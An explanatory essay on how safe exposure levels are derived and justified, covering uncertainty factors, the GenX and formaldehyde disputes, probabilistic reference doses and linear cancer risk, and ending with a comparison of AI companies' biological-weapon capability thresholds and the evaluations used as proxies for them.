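EPA and industry have publicly argued most about the critical effect. GenX activates PPARα, a receptor that helps control how the liver handles fat. In rodents, strong activation enlarges the liver and can eventually cause tumours, but many toxicologists think that human livers do not respond this way. In *Request for Correction of GenX Chemicals Toxicity Assessment*, written on behalf of Chemours, which uses GenX in its manufacturing, Israel (2022) petitioned EPA to withdraw its value. Israel argued that the liver damage was specific to rodents and that EPA had inflated its uncertainty factors. EPA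 refused in June 2022.

EPA had two reasons for keeping the liver effects. First, it doubted that PPARα explained all the damage, partly because nobody had tested GenX in mice without the receptor. Researchers at ToxStrategies have since done that experiment and report that the lesions in EPA's analysis did not appear in those mice. Second, EPA held that effects through PPARα could be relevant to people, citing experiments in which drugs that activate the receptor switched on many of the same genes in human liver tissue. Thompson and colleagues reply that human liver cells needed about ten times the GenX concentration that rodent cells did before those genes responded. The new experiments largely answer the first objection, but the second is still open because the human cells did respond at the higher concentration.

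Even if the liver effects are irrelevant to people, choosing another effect to replace them involves judgement. Thompson and colleagues calculated 16 candidate reference doses from different effects, ranging from 0.0003 to 0.05 mg/kg/day. They did not choose the lowest, which came from reduced blood fats in the female offspring of exposed mice. The study had found this effect even at its lowest dose, so the calculation started from a LOAEL and needed an extra factor of 10. They preferred the corresponding result for male offspring, which they could model and which gave 0.01. Their choice is defensible, but toxicologists normally handle uncertainty about an effect by applying a factor rather than setting the effect aside. Damage to the placenta in mice also gave 0.001, which lends their final figure some support.

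Five employees of ToxStrategies, a consulting firm that had commented on EPA's draft on behalf of Chemours, wrote the 2026 paper. The 18-month mouse study is a Chemours report from a contract laboratory. Chemours has an interest in a higher limit, but both sides rely on industry data, since EPA's critical study came from DuPont, another chemical company. Such interests matter more for choices that data cannot settle, such as reducing the factor for missing studies to 1.

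### A limit for substances that nobody has tested

The formula needs at least one usable toxicity study, and many substances that turn up in food or water in tiny amounts have none. For these, toxicologists use a generic limit called the threshold of toxicological concern (TTC). They sorted several hundred well-studied chemicals into three groups, known as Cramer classes, according to their molecular structure. In each class they found the NOAEL that about 95% of the chemicals exceeded, then divided it by the usual 100. For Cramer class III, whose structures give the most cause for concern, the calculation is:

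0.15 mg/kg/day ÷ 100 = 0.0015 mg/kg/day

A 60 kg adult could therefore take in 0.09 mg a day of an untested class III substance before anyone needed to investigate further. The limit depends on the new substance resembling those in the database. By design, about one chemical in twenty will have a NOAEL below the starting figure of 0.15, and for those chemicals the margin is smaller than 100.

Thompson and colleagues use the TTC to argue that EPA was too cautious about GenX. In an earlier analysis that Thompson co-wrote, reference doses were on average about six times as high as the TTC for the same class, but EPA's value for GenX is 500 times lower than the TTC. This shows that EPA's value is unusual, but not that it is wrong, because evidence about a particular chemical takes precedence over a generic limit. The NOAEL for liver effects in mice is about 0.1 mg/kg/day, close to the 0.15 mg/kg/day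 from which the TTC is derived, so exceptional toxicity in animals does not explain the very low limit. The difference arises because EPA divided the mouse dose by about 7 and then by 3,000, whereas the TTC calculation divides by 100 and includes no factor for missing data. An untested chemical can therefore have a much higher provisional limit than one that EPA has assessed and found too little studied.

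## How much risk remains at a toxicological safe level?

EPA describes a reference dose as "likely to be without an appreciable risk" of harm over a lifetime, and the World Health Organization (WHO) used similar words when it introduced the acceptable daily intake. Neither has set a binding figure for what counts as an appreciable risk. Nielsen, Heiger-Bernays and colleagues (2023) write in *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty in estimating risks* that regulators in practice assume no risk below the reference value and some unspecified risk above it. But people differ in sensitivity. Someone with kidney disease may have a lower threshold than a healthy person, and in a large population a few people's thresholds may lie below the official safe level.

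In 2002 Dale Hattis and colleagues proposed a "straw man" quantitative definition of the reference dose. Under it, regulators would have to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people in the general population suffer a minimally adverse effect at that dose. For an identifiable sensitive group, the figure would be 1 in 1,000. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, a 2013 review by Martin and colleagues, reports that official guidance has since mentioned 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million as examples of negligible risk.

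No animal study can directly check a rate as low as the 1 in 100,000 that Hattis proposed. A test with 50 rats in each group can miss an effect that occurs in 10% of the animals, which is ten thousand times that rate. Estimates of the dose that harms 1 in 100,000 can also differ by several orders of magnitude between curves that fit the same results equally well.

### The target human dose

*Guidance Document on Evaluating and Expressing Uncertainty in Hazard Characterization* (2017), published by the UN chemical safety programme (IPCS), sets out a method for stating the remaining risk openly. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015) explains the theory behind it. The method estimates a target human dose, the dose at which a fraction *I* of the population suffers an effect of size *M* or larger. The estimate is a range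 because nobody knows that dose exactly. Regulators who want 95% confidence set the "probabilistic reference dose" at the value that the true dose has only a 5% chance of falling below.

Chiu and Slob work through a study of a chemical that changed rats' body weight. They set *M* at a 5% change in weight and *I* at 1% of people.

| Dose that causes a 5% change in body weight | 90% range (mg/kg/day) |
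|---|---|
| In the rats | 5.6 to 11 |
| In a person of average sensitivity | 0.53 to 5.5 |
| In the most sensitive 1% of people | 0.031 to 1.4 |

The first range comes from curves fitted to the rat data. To get the second, Chiu and Slob scale the dose for body size, then allow for the chemical being up to about three times more or less toxic to people than the scaling predicts. The third range also allows for differences among people, using data on how volunteers and patients absorb and respond to substances, mostly drugs. Its upper end is about 45 times its lower end.

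The probabilistic reference dose is 0.031 mg/kg/day. The traditional method would divide 5.6 by 100 and get 0.056 mg/kg/day, nearly twice as much, without estimating what share of people that dose might affect or how confident regulators could be in the estimate. By a rough calculation from the published ranges, they could be about 85% confident that it affects no more than 1% of people, or 95% confident that it affects no more than about 3%.

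The values of *M*, *I* and the confidence level are policy choices. A 5% fall in the proportion of red cells in the blood may be harmless to a healthy person and harmful to someone with anaemia, so biology alone does not determine *M*. An *I* of 1% might be acceptable for a slight change in a liver enzyme, but not for birth defects. A regulator who wants more confidence has to accept a lower limit and its drawbacks. The traditional calculation also depends on these choices. The size of effect at the point of departure stands in for *M*, and the uncertainty factors imply some combination of *I* and confidence, though nobody has to state it.

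### A worked example: a dry-cleaning solvent

Perchloroethylene (PCE), a solvent long used in dry cleaning, can damage the nervous system. EPA's reference concentration, the airborne equivalent of a reference dose, is 0.0059 parts per million (ppm). One of the studies behind it tested the visual memory of 65 dry-cleaning workers in Detroit. Workers who breathed an average of 23.2 ppm on the job scored 6% lower than those who breathed 11.2 ppm, and workers at 40.8 ppm scored 14% lower.

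Nielsen and colleagues used this study to estimate the risk at EPA's limit. They took the 12 ppm difference between the two lower groups and converted it from working hours to continuous exposure, which gave 4.3 ppm. They then replaced each fixed uncertainty factor with a median and a spread, defined as the ratio of the factor's 95th percentile to its median.

| Factor | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|
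| From the lowest dose with an effect to a dose without one | 10 | 3 |
| From that dose to the dose for a 5% effect | 1/3 | 4.7 |
| Human differences, for *I* = 1 in 100 | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| Human differences, for *I* = 1 in 1,000 | 20.4 | 7.0 |

The second median is below 1 because the dose for a 5% effect is typically about three times the NOAEL. To find the central estimate of the target human dose, Nielsen and colleagues divide the starting dose by the medians multiplied together. For 1 in 100 people:

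4.3 ppm ÷ (10 × 1/3 × 9.7) = 0.13 ppm

The spreads combine differently. The method takes the logarithm of each spread, squares it, adds up the squares and takes the square root. Raising 10 to that power gives the combined spread:

10^√[(log 3)² + (log 4.7)² + (log 4.3)²] = about 11

0.13 ppm ÷ 11 = about 0.01 ppm

So they are 95% confident that breathing 0.01 ppm continuously would cause a 5% loss on the memory test in no more than 1 in 100 people. For 1 in 1,000 people, the same method starts from a central estimate of 0.06 ppm and a combined spread of about 15, which gives a final value of 0.004 ppm. EPA's 0.0059 ppm lies between these two final values, so the upper bound on its risk is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

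In this example, the allowed dose depends heavily on policy choices. A regulator that accepts 50% confidence could allow 0.13 ppm for the 1 in 100 target, eleven times the dose at 95% confidence. Hattis's far stricter standard would allow about 0.0008 ppm, roughly an eighth of EPA's value, if the same assumptions about human differences hold at 1 in 100,000, but nobody has data on how the most sensitive 1 in 100,000 people respond to PCE.

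In a second version of the analysis, Nielsen and colleagues estimated the dose for a 5% effect directly from the workers' scores. This gave 3.6 ppm with a spread of only 1.9, and the final doses rose to 0.08 ppm for 1 in 100 people and 0.02 ppm for 1 in 1,000. That puts the risk at EPA's limit below 1 in 1,000. The second version is more credible because it replaces two generic conversions with measurements from the people studied. But the study had no unexposed group, and even the workers with the least exposure may have scored worse than normal for their age. It also included no children, whom the limit is supposed to protect.

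Taking both versions together, Nielsen and colleagues estimate with 95% confidence that the risk of memory loss at EPA's limit is between 0.3 and 1.5 in 1,000. Using EPA's cancer estimate for PCE, they put the cancer risk at about 1 in 100,000 at the same concentration. A small loss on a memory test is much less serious than cancer, so a higher risk of it may be reasonable. But the hundredfold difference arose without EPA deciding on it, because the agency uses separate methods for the two kinds of harm and only one of them produces a probability.

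### Most reference doses, recalculated

In *Beyond the RfD*, Chiu, Axelrad and colleagues (2018) applied the IPCS method to 1,464 reference doses derived from animal data, covering 608 chemicals. The traditional values were generally within a factor of ten of the probabilistic ones for a 1% incidence, which is fairly good agreement for a method that began with an arbitrary factor of 100. But at the traditional reference dose, the upper 95% bound on the share of people affected was often several per cent, thousands of times the 1 in 100,000 in Hattis's proposal.

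Nielsen and colleagues summarise the same analysis more favourably, putting the risk at most reference doses between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. They also report that the risk ranges from below 1 in 10,000 at some reference doses to a maximum of 62%. The effects range from altered blood chemistry to death, so a high incidence is not always alarming, but EPA uses the phrase "without appreciable risk" whatever the effect.

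An upper bound of several per cent means that the evidence cannot rule out, with 95% confidence, that several per cent of people are ill. The best estimate may be far lower, and a poor study can produce a high upper bound even for a chemical that harms nobody. For PCE, the central estimate of the dose that affects 1 in 1,000 people is 0.06 ppm, ten times EPA's limit, so the most likely incidence at the limit is well below 1 in 1,000.

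Better studies could narrow many of the ranges. Chiu and colleagues found that the largest source of uncertainty was the lack of benchmark dose estimates, which toxicologists could often fix by reanalysing old data or running a larger animal study. The next largest was uncertainty about how much people differ, which is harder to reduce because researchers cannot ethically give toxic doses to volunteers.

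### Is dividing by 100 over-cautious?

The complaint that 10 × 10 multiplies one worst case by another is mathematically sound. Suppose each factor of 10 is a 95th percentile with a median of about 3.2, as an early proposal for probabilistic limits assumed. By the rule used for PCE, the 95th percentile of the product is about 51, not 100, because one factor is usually moderate when the other is extreme. With four such factors, the 95th percentile is 1,000, while multiplying the four 10s gives 10,000. The complaint is therefore stronger against a total like the 3,000 that EPA used for GenX than against the usual 100.

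The weak premise is that 10 is a worst case, which Renwick did not claim. In the IPCS method, the factor needed to protect all but the most sensitive 1% of people has a 90% range of about 2.2 to 42. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 9.7, so the traditional 10 is close to the middle. For a mouse study, the midpoints are about 11 for body size, 1 for other differences between species and 9.7 for differences among people. Their product is about 107, so dividing by 100 is a typical allowance for a 1% target. For the rats in Chiu and Slob's example, the product is about 45, so 100 includes some extra caution, but not enough for 95% confidence.

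Thompson and colleagues ran the same check on the limit they proposed for GenX, 0.001 mg/kg/day. The probabilistic reference dose was 0.0005 mg/kg/day, so by the IPCS method their limit is twice as high as it should be for 95% confidence at a 1% incidence. EPA's value is still more than 150 times lower than the probabilistic dose. This supports their view that EPA's value is unusually strict, but the probabilistic calculation leaves out an allowance for missing studies, which was one of the main points in dispute.

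Martin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the factor of 100 from other data. They estimate that 15 to 20% of chemicals would need a larger factor when the safe level is based on a rat study. In other analyses they review, the share ranges from under 5% to nearly 40%, depending mainly on the assumed distributions. They also cite an estimate by Renwick and Lazarus that the factor of 10 for differences between people leaves about 162 healthy adults per million unprotected, sixteen times the rate in Hattis's proposal.

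Some groups are much more sensitive than healthy adults. According to several studies in the review, the usual allowance for differences between people is too small for about 30% of chemicals in the first two months of life. For some chemicals that the body breaks down with the enzyme CYP2D6, the allowance would need to be up to 52-fold to protect 99% of people with a slow version of the enzyme. These figures can overstate the danger, because the body may have other ways of clearing the same chemical. The young are also not always more vulnerable. In a survey of rodent cancer studies, younger animals were more susceptible in 37% of studies and older ones in 53%.

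Safe levels also include some caution beyond the factor of 100. Toxicologists normally start from the most sensitive effect in the most sensitive species, and Chiu and Slob point out that this can make a limit stricter than it appears, especially when there are many studies to choose from. If the chosen effect does not occur in people, the limit protects them from a harm they would never have suffered. This caution varies between chemicals and is hard to quantify, so it cannot reliably replace a larger factor when people are more sensitive than the animals.

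Martin and colleagues stress that whether a factor of 100 is over-cautious also depends on how much protection regulators want. The factor is often more than enough to limit a mild effect to 1% incidence with 50% confidence, but it usually falls short of Hattis's target of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. Critics and defenders of the factor can therefore both be right about the same chemical if they have different targets.

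### Many chemicals at once

A person who stays below every official limit may still take in dozens of chemicals together. Scientific committees advising the European Commission have argued that a mixture of substances that act in different ways should cause negligible concern if each is safe on its own. Martin and colleagues object that this assumes there is no risk at the limits, which nobody has shown. If 100 chemicals each independently harm 0.01% of people, together they harm about 1%.

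Chemicals that act in the same way pose a further problem because their doses can add up. Suppose ten chemicals damage the liver in the same way, and someone takes in a fifth of the harmful dose of each. No single chemical would have done any damage, but the total is twice the harmful dose. Martin and colleagues report that adding doses has predicted the effects of mixtures in mammals well, and that they know of no mammalian study in which assuming independent action gave correct predictions for chemicals with a shared toxic effect.

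Toxicologists no longer count mixtures as a reason for the factor of 100, so any protection against mixtures comes mostly from people usually taking in much less than the limit. That may be enough for many substances, but it depends on actual diets and workplaces, not on the factor.

### Have regulators adopted the method?

The US National Academies recommended in 2009 that EPA redefine the reference dose as a dose with a stated risk. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions*, a 2023 consensus statement by researchers, repeated the advice. Yet Chiu (2024), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Methods in Risk Assessment*, told an EPA workshop that none of the proposals made since the 1990s had "caught on" in regulatory practice. Many people saw no need for them because the existing assessments seemed to work. Agencies are under little pressure to follow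 the IPCS guidance because it represents the views of its expert authors and is not WHO policy.

Another likely obstacle is that someone would have to sign a document accepting that a stated share of the population may suffer an effect, and "probably fewer than 1 in 100" is harder to defend in public than "without appreciable risk".

The older wording makes it hard to weigh the cost of reducing an exposure against the benefit. The NRC can put a dollar value on avoiding a small dose of radiation because it has a risk coefficient. EPA cannot do the same for the non-cancer effects of most chemicals, because a reference dose does not estimate how many people are harmed above or below it. If halving an exposure would cost $10 million, the agency cannot compare that cost with the illness prevented.

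EPA scientists have tried the method on acrolein, an irritant found in smoke, but by April 2026 the agency had not written a probabilistic approach into its rules, according to Thompson and colleagues. *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* (2025) goes further, using toxicity data for 10,145 substances to sort chemicals by hazard. *Health Risk Assessment of Dietary Chemical Exposures*, a review from December 2025, still describes setting a daily intake by dividing a NOAEL by a factor that is often 100.

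In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut its tolerable daily intake for bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) disputes that limit. Its own probabilistic calculation gave 200 nanograms, a thousand times as much, according to BeverageDaily's *‘Bisphenol A in food is a health risk’* (2023). EFSA had based its limit on changes in the immune systems of mice, and BfR questioned whether those changes were harmful or relevant to people. The IPCS method can quantify the uncertainty about a chosen effect, but the two agencies disagreed about which effect to choose.

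## What does toxicology do when it assumes that no dose is safe?

For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, US regulators have usually assumed that any dose carries some risk, as radiation specialists do under the LNT model. Dividing a harmful dose by an uncertainty factor therefore cannot produce a risk-free dose, so regulators choose a level of risk and calculate the dose that matches it.

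### A straight line to zero

Toxicologists start from a benchmark dose for tumours in test animals or exposed workers. In an animal study this is usually the BMDL₁₀, for a 10% extra risk, scaled to people. In worker studies, where the extra cancers are rarer, they often start from a smaller risk, such as 1%. Below the point of departure the data say little about the shape of the curve, so they draw a straight line from there to zero dose and zero extra risk. The steepness of the line is called the slope factor:

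slope factor = 0.1 ÷ BMDL₁₀

extra lifetime risk = slope factor × daily dose

Suppose a rat study gives a BMDL₁₀ of 2 mg/kg/day after scaling, and the regulator will tolerate a lifetime risk of 1 in a million:

0.1 ÷ 2 mg/kg/day = 0.05 per mg/kg/day

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 per mg/kg/day = 0.00002 mg/kg/day

A 60 kg adult could take in 0.0012 mg a day. Dividing the same BMDL₁₀ by the traditional factor of 100 would allow 1.2 mg a day, a thousand times as much, and on the straight line, the risk at that intake is 1 in 1,000. Both calculations use the same rat data, but the limits differ because the methods rest on different assumptions about doses too low for any experiment to test, and because of how much risk the regulator accepts.

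### From a ban to a "virtually safe" dose

The US Congress first dealt with carcinogens in food by banning them. The Delaney clause of 1958 forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The ban depends only on the hazard, however little of the additive people eat, so the FDA needs neither a tolerable risk nor a model to apply it.

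A ban on any amount of a carcinogen is hard to apply to traces. In 1962 Congress made an exception for carcinogenic drugs given to livestock, provided that an approved test found no residue in the meat. Chemists kept improving their tests, so the FDA had to decide how small a residue a test should be able to detect.

In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute proposed a way to estimate a "virtually safe" dose, which they defined as one with a tumour risk of 1 in 100 million. If none of 100 animals develops a tumour at a given dose, the true rate could still be as high as 4.5%, at 99% confidence. They proposed starting from that upper limit and following a deliberately shallow S-shaped curve down to the dose where the risk is 1 in 100 million.

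In this example, Mantel and Bryan's curve reaches a risk of 1 in 100 million at about 1/8,000 of the tested dose. A straight line from the same starting point reaches that risk at 1/4,500,000 of the tested dose. For a risk of 1 in a million, the fractions are about 1/1,100 for the curve and 1/45,000 for the line. Mantel and Bryan meant their curve to be cautious, but the straight line that regulators later preferred is far stricter.

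EPA adopted the linear approach almost 40 years ago, according to the news organisation ProPublica. The agency's 2005 cancer guidelines made it the default when scientists have not established how a chemical causes tumours. OEHHA (2026), California's office for assessing environmental health hazards, quotes the guidelines as also requiring it for chemicals that react with DNA and directly cause mutations. To use a threshold instead, an assessor needs good evidence of how the chemical causes tumours.

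### Where did 1 in a million come from?

In 1973 the FDA proposed using Mantel and Bryan's method for livestock drugs, including their target risk of 1 in 100 million. Its final rule, in 1977, raised the target to 1 in a million. The agency reasoned that this would still not add significantly to anyone's risk of cancer and would allow more drugs to be used. Kathryn Kelly traced this history in *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991) and concluded that 1 in a million was arbitrary. By her account, Mantel said that he and Bryan had pulled the original 1 in 100 million out of a hat.

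A risk of 1 in a million is easier to defend as a point below which regulators need not investigate. It would raise a 25% lifetime risk of fatal cancer to 25.0001%, and few people would change how they live because of that. But the same could be said of 1 in 100,000, and the FDA had no survey or comparison of risks to justify choosing 1 in a million instead.

EPA mostly treats the 1-in-a-million figure as a goal. In a 1989 decision on benzene, it accepted a lifetime risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, while aiming to keep as many people as possible below 1 in a million.

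The Delaney clause does not allow even that much. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve two dyes for cosmetics and drugs, with estimated lifetime cancer risks of at most 1 in 9 million and 1 in 19 billion. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the version of the clause covering colourings had no exception for trivial risks. Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause in 1996, but it still applies to additives. In January 2025 the FDA cited it when banning the dye Red No. 3 from food, although the agency said the dye causes cancer in male rats through a process that does not occur in people.

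### Why do radiation limits allow a higher risk?

Radiation protection also assumes that risk rises in a straight line with dose, but its limits correspond to much higher risks. The radiation figures below count deaths from cancer, while the chemical figures generally count cases, so the gap is slightly larger than it looks.

| Benchmark | Lifetime risk |
|---|---|
| EPA's goal for a carcinogen in air | 1 in 1,000,000 |
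| EPA's usual ceiling for the most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 |
| US benchmark for a significant risk from a workplace chemical | 1 in 1,000 |
| ICRP public limit, 1 mSv every year | 1 in 250 |
| ICRP worker limit, 20 mSv every year | 1 in 28 |

The numbers differ partly because they serve different purposes. Kocher and Hoffman (1991), in *Regulating Environmental Carcinogens*, described radiation protection as a top-down system in which regulators set a ceiling and then require operators to reduce doses further. Chemical regulators start from a very low goal and allow exceptions above it. Comparing the radiation limit with EPA's ceiling instead of its goal shrinks the gap for the public from 4,000-fold to 40-fold. This defence of the radiation limits depends on ALARA, the requirement to keep reducing doses below the ceiling as far as is reasonably achievable.

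Natural background radiation is another reason. At 5% per sievert, a lifetime risk of 1 in a million corresponds to 0.02 mSv, which the average UK resident receives from natural sources in about three days. A regulator could hardly enforce a lifetime limit that small. The public dose limit also covers many sources, whereas EPA's figures usually apply to one chemical or one type of factory. A slope factor is deliberately an upper estimate, often based on animal data, while the ICRP's coefficient is closer to a best estimate from human data. The real risk at a chemical limit may therefore be well below the calculated risk.

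These reasons explain much of the gap for the public but less of it for workers, whose calculated risk from radiation can be about 36 times the benchmark for a workplace chemical. The best remaining argument is that few workers receive close to 20 mSv every year.

### Formaldehyde with and without the straight line

Formaldehyde is a gas that manufacturers use in glues, plastics and wood panels. Fires and car engines also release it, and the human body makes small amounts. In August 2024 EPA's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), its central programme for assessing chemicals, published a linear cancer estimate based on cases among industrial workers of cancer of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose. It estimated roughly 1 extra case per 100,000 people for each microgram per cubic metre of air they breathe over a lifetime. A risk of 1 in a million corresponds to about 0.1 micrograms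 per cubic metre.

ProPublica analysed EPA data and found that the risk from outdoor formaldehyde exceeds that goal in every US census block. The average risk is about 20 in a million by EPA's official estimates, or 77 in a million if myeloid leukaemia is included. EPA scientists left this blood cancer out of their final figure because they disagreed about its certainty.

EPA used the IRIS figures in its January 2025 risk evaluation under the Toxic Substances Control Act. In December 2025, under a new administration, it proposed to stop using them. EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) treats eye and nose irritation as the critical effect and argues that preventing it will also prevent cancer.

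| | January 2025 evaluation | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Point of departure for irritation | 0.5 ppm | 0.3 ppm |
| Factor for human differences | 3 | 1 |
| Short-term level treated as safe | 0.167 ppm | 0.3 ppm |
| Long-term cancer risk | Straight line to zero | No separate calculation |

The Attorneys General of New York, California and other states (2026) told EPA in a joint objection that the level treated as safe nearly doubles. The lower point of departure would by itself reduce that level, but the smaller factor more than offsets the reduction.

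The change for long-term exposure is much larger. A concentration of 0.3 ppm is about 370 micrograms per cubic metre, so the 2024 line gives:

370 × 1 in 100,000 = 0.37%, or about 1 in 270

That is the risk of breathing 0.3 ppm continuously for life. Someone exposed only at work, for 40 years of eight-hour shifts, would have about a tenth of that risk. Under the draft, neither person has any expected cancer risk. The straight line puts the concentration that carries a 1 in a million risk about 3,700 times below the one EPA now proposes to treat as protective for any length of exposure.

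### EPA's case for a threshold

EPA bases its argument on how the cancer develops. At high concentrations, formaldehyde kills cells in the lining of the nose, and repeated regrowth of the tissue gives mutations more chances to arise and spread. In rats this extra growth does not appear below about 1 ppm, and the World Health Organization reported in 2010 that workers with average exposures up to that level had no excess of nasopharyngeal cancer. Irritation begins at lower concentrations. EPA says that irritation depends much more on the concentration than on how long a person breathes formaldehyde, so it applies a short-term figure to a lifetime.

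Two of EPA's advisory committees had advised it to move in this direction. The Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals (SACC) said in 2024 that EPA should not use the IRIS cancer slope, and that it could consider preventing irritation as a way to protect against cancer too. It suggested a factor of 1 or 3 for differences between people. The Human Studies Review Board thought no factor was necessary and that irritation "could be used as a lower bound for potential adverse effects". EPA (2025) announced that the draft needed no further peer review because it followed this advice.

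OEHHA notes that the SACC reached no consensus, and that a minority of its members agreed with EPA's earlier view that mutations contribute to nasopharyngeal cancer. A National Academies panel had also endorsed the methods IRIS used to reach that view. EPA replies, correctly, that the panel did not assess the hazard itself, but the panel did examine how IRIS had weighed the evidence on mechanisms.

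Nancy Beck and Lynn Dekleva, who now run the EPA office responsible for the draft, previously worked for the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade group. In 2022, Dekleva urged EPA to adopt a threshold for formaldehyde, according to ProPublica. EPA says its ethics advisers approved their involvement.

### California's objections

OEHHA argues that EPA's own guidelines call for a straight line between dose and risk for chemicals like formaldehyde. Formaldehyde binds to DNA and causes mutations directly, and researchers have found genetic damage in the nasal tissue of exposed people. Regrowth after cell death may well cause most of the tumours at high concentrations, but direct DNA damage could still add a smaller risk at concentrations too low to kill cells. EPA would need to rule this out before setting the risk at zero.

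IRIS also concluded from studies of people that inhaled formaldehyde causes leukaemia, but nobody has established how. The SACC doubted that much formaldehyde gets past the nose and airways, which makes the link harder to explain. But if the link is real, damage to nasal tissue is not enough evidence that preventing irritation prevents leukaemia. The 2005 guidelines allow an assessment to present results from more than one method when scientists are divided, so EPA could have published the linear and threshold figures side by side.

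The 0.3 ppm figure can also be challenged as a safe level for irritation. One of the main studies tested 41 healthy adults aged 20 to 40 and classed about half of them as hypersensitive, but by their reaction to carbon dioxide, not formaldehyde. OEHHA cites another study in which nose and throat irritation was more common above about 0.065 ppm. It also notes that the World Health Organization applied a factor of 5 to two of the experiments that EPA used.

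A 1983 experiment in EPA's own table of evidence raises a similar doubt. Volunteers felt no discomfort at 0.24 ppm for the first two hours but reported some during the next three. This concentration is below the proposed level, and the delayed discomfort suggests that the length of exposure matters after all. A threshold for nasal cancer is scientifically reasonable and has international support, but a factor of 1 leaves no safety margin if the irritation figure is slightly too high.

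### Where the dispute stands

The draft would keep EPA's finding that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk, and the same 58 of 63 uses would still contribute to that risk. For five of the 58, including some adhesives and laboratory chemicals, inhalation by workers would no longer count, but skin contact would. In its *Revised Draft Executive Summary of the Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* (2025), EPA infers from the absence of a short-term risk to people living near factories that they face no cancer risk either.

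Comments closed on 2 February 2026, and the change was apparently still a proposal going into December. In September, EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* page still listed the draft as the latest step. In October, *The Trump Administration's Pro-Cancer Agenda* (2026), a brief by the environmental campaign group NRDC, described the change as an effort that had yet to succeed. EPA missed its January 2026 deadline to propose restrictions on formaldehyde, and the law requires a final rule by 4 January 2027.

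EPA has meanwhile moved away from IRIS for other chemicals. In a memorandum on 27 April 2026, its deputy administrator, David Fotouhi, told the agency's offices to review their past use of IRIS values and take charge of their own risk assessments. According to *EPA Moves to Dismantle the IRIS Centralized Chemical Risk Assessment* (2026), by Targ, Leopold and colleagues, lawyers who advise industry, he criticises IRIS for combining so many cautious assumptions that its "safe" levels fall far below natural ones. The formaldehyde goal gives that criticism some support. But the memorandum supplies no replacement values, and Targ and colleagues expect that different offices may now use different figures. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Directed a Shift Away from Using IRIS Values* (2026) reports that EPA had already questioned the IRIS value for ethylene oxide, a gas used to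 sterilise medical equipment, suggesting that the gas could be five times safer than IRIS had estimated.

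## How are AI capability thresholds set and justified today?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models write their own capability thresholds. No international body recommends levels as the ICRP does for radiation, and no government agency calculates them as the EPA does for chemicals. The main examples are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models. OpenAI also wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. All three companies have a threshold for help with biological weapons, which makes it a good example to trace from wording to consequences.

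### One threshold in three versions

Each company has a threshold for models that could help people with limited skills or resources.

| | Who gets the help | What the help lets them do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | None given |
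| OpenAI | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |

The baseline matters because it determines the uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using the model. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon with the tools of 2021, a 5% chance with the best model now on sale and a 6% chance with a new one. The new model's uplift is five percentage points against the 2021 baseline but only one point against the model now on sale. If a company always compared its new model with the previous one, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any model crossing the threshold. Fixing the baseline at a past date prevents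 this.

It is still unclear whether five points would be enough, because Anthropic's threshold requires a model to help "significantly" and OpenAI's requires "meaningful" assistance, and neither company quantifies its term. Google calls its threshold a capability level but defines it partly by risk, since it depends on expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore requires estimating how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

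Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold, for help with new kinds of weapon. Anthropic (2026) revised its version in May to more closely match the threat that concerned it. A model now crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist and carry out the whole project, from designing the agent to releasing it. Such a team would have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from top programmes. Anthropic suggests that there are perhaps hundreds of these specialists, and it is concerned with weapons whose effects would be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. These details make the threshold easier to picture, but they don't include how likely the outcome would have to be. OpenAI's higher tier covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological threat by itself when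 connected to laboratory equipment.

### What do the tests measure?

Companies cannot test directly whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, so they test related abilities. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs tests that it describes as proxies, and it decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model may have reached a new tier. For the novice tier, relevant abilities include matching a specialist at troubleshooting an experiment and supplying accurate details that a non-specialist would struggle to find online.

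A threshold of this kind uses a test score as a proxy for a capability, and the capability as a proxy for risk. A radiation worker's badge is also an indirect measure, but a laboratory can check it by exposing it to a known dose. Nobody can check a biology test this directly, because that would mean letting novices build weapons.

OpenAI uses low scores on some tests to help rule out a dangerous capability, but it does not treat high scores as enough to establish one. For example, a model that cannot explain why an experiment failed is unlikely to guide a beginner through a difficult project, but even a model that can explain the failure may not make up for the beginner's lack of laboratory practice. After the tests, OpenAI considers other evidence, such as more expensive evaluations by outside organisations and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. It treats the results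 of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better prompts or tools.

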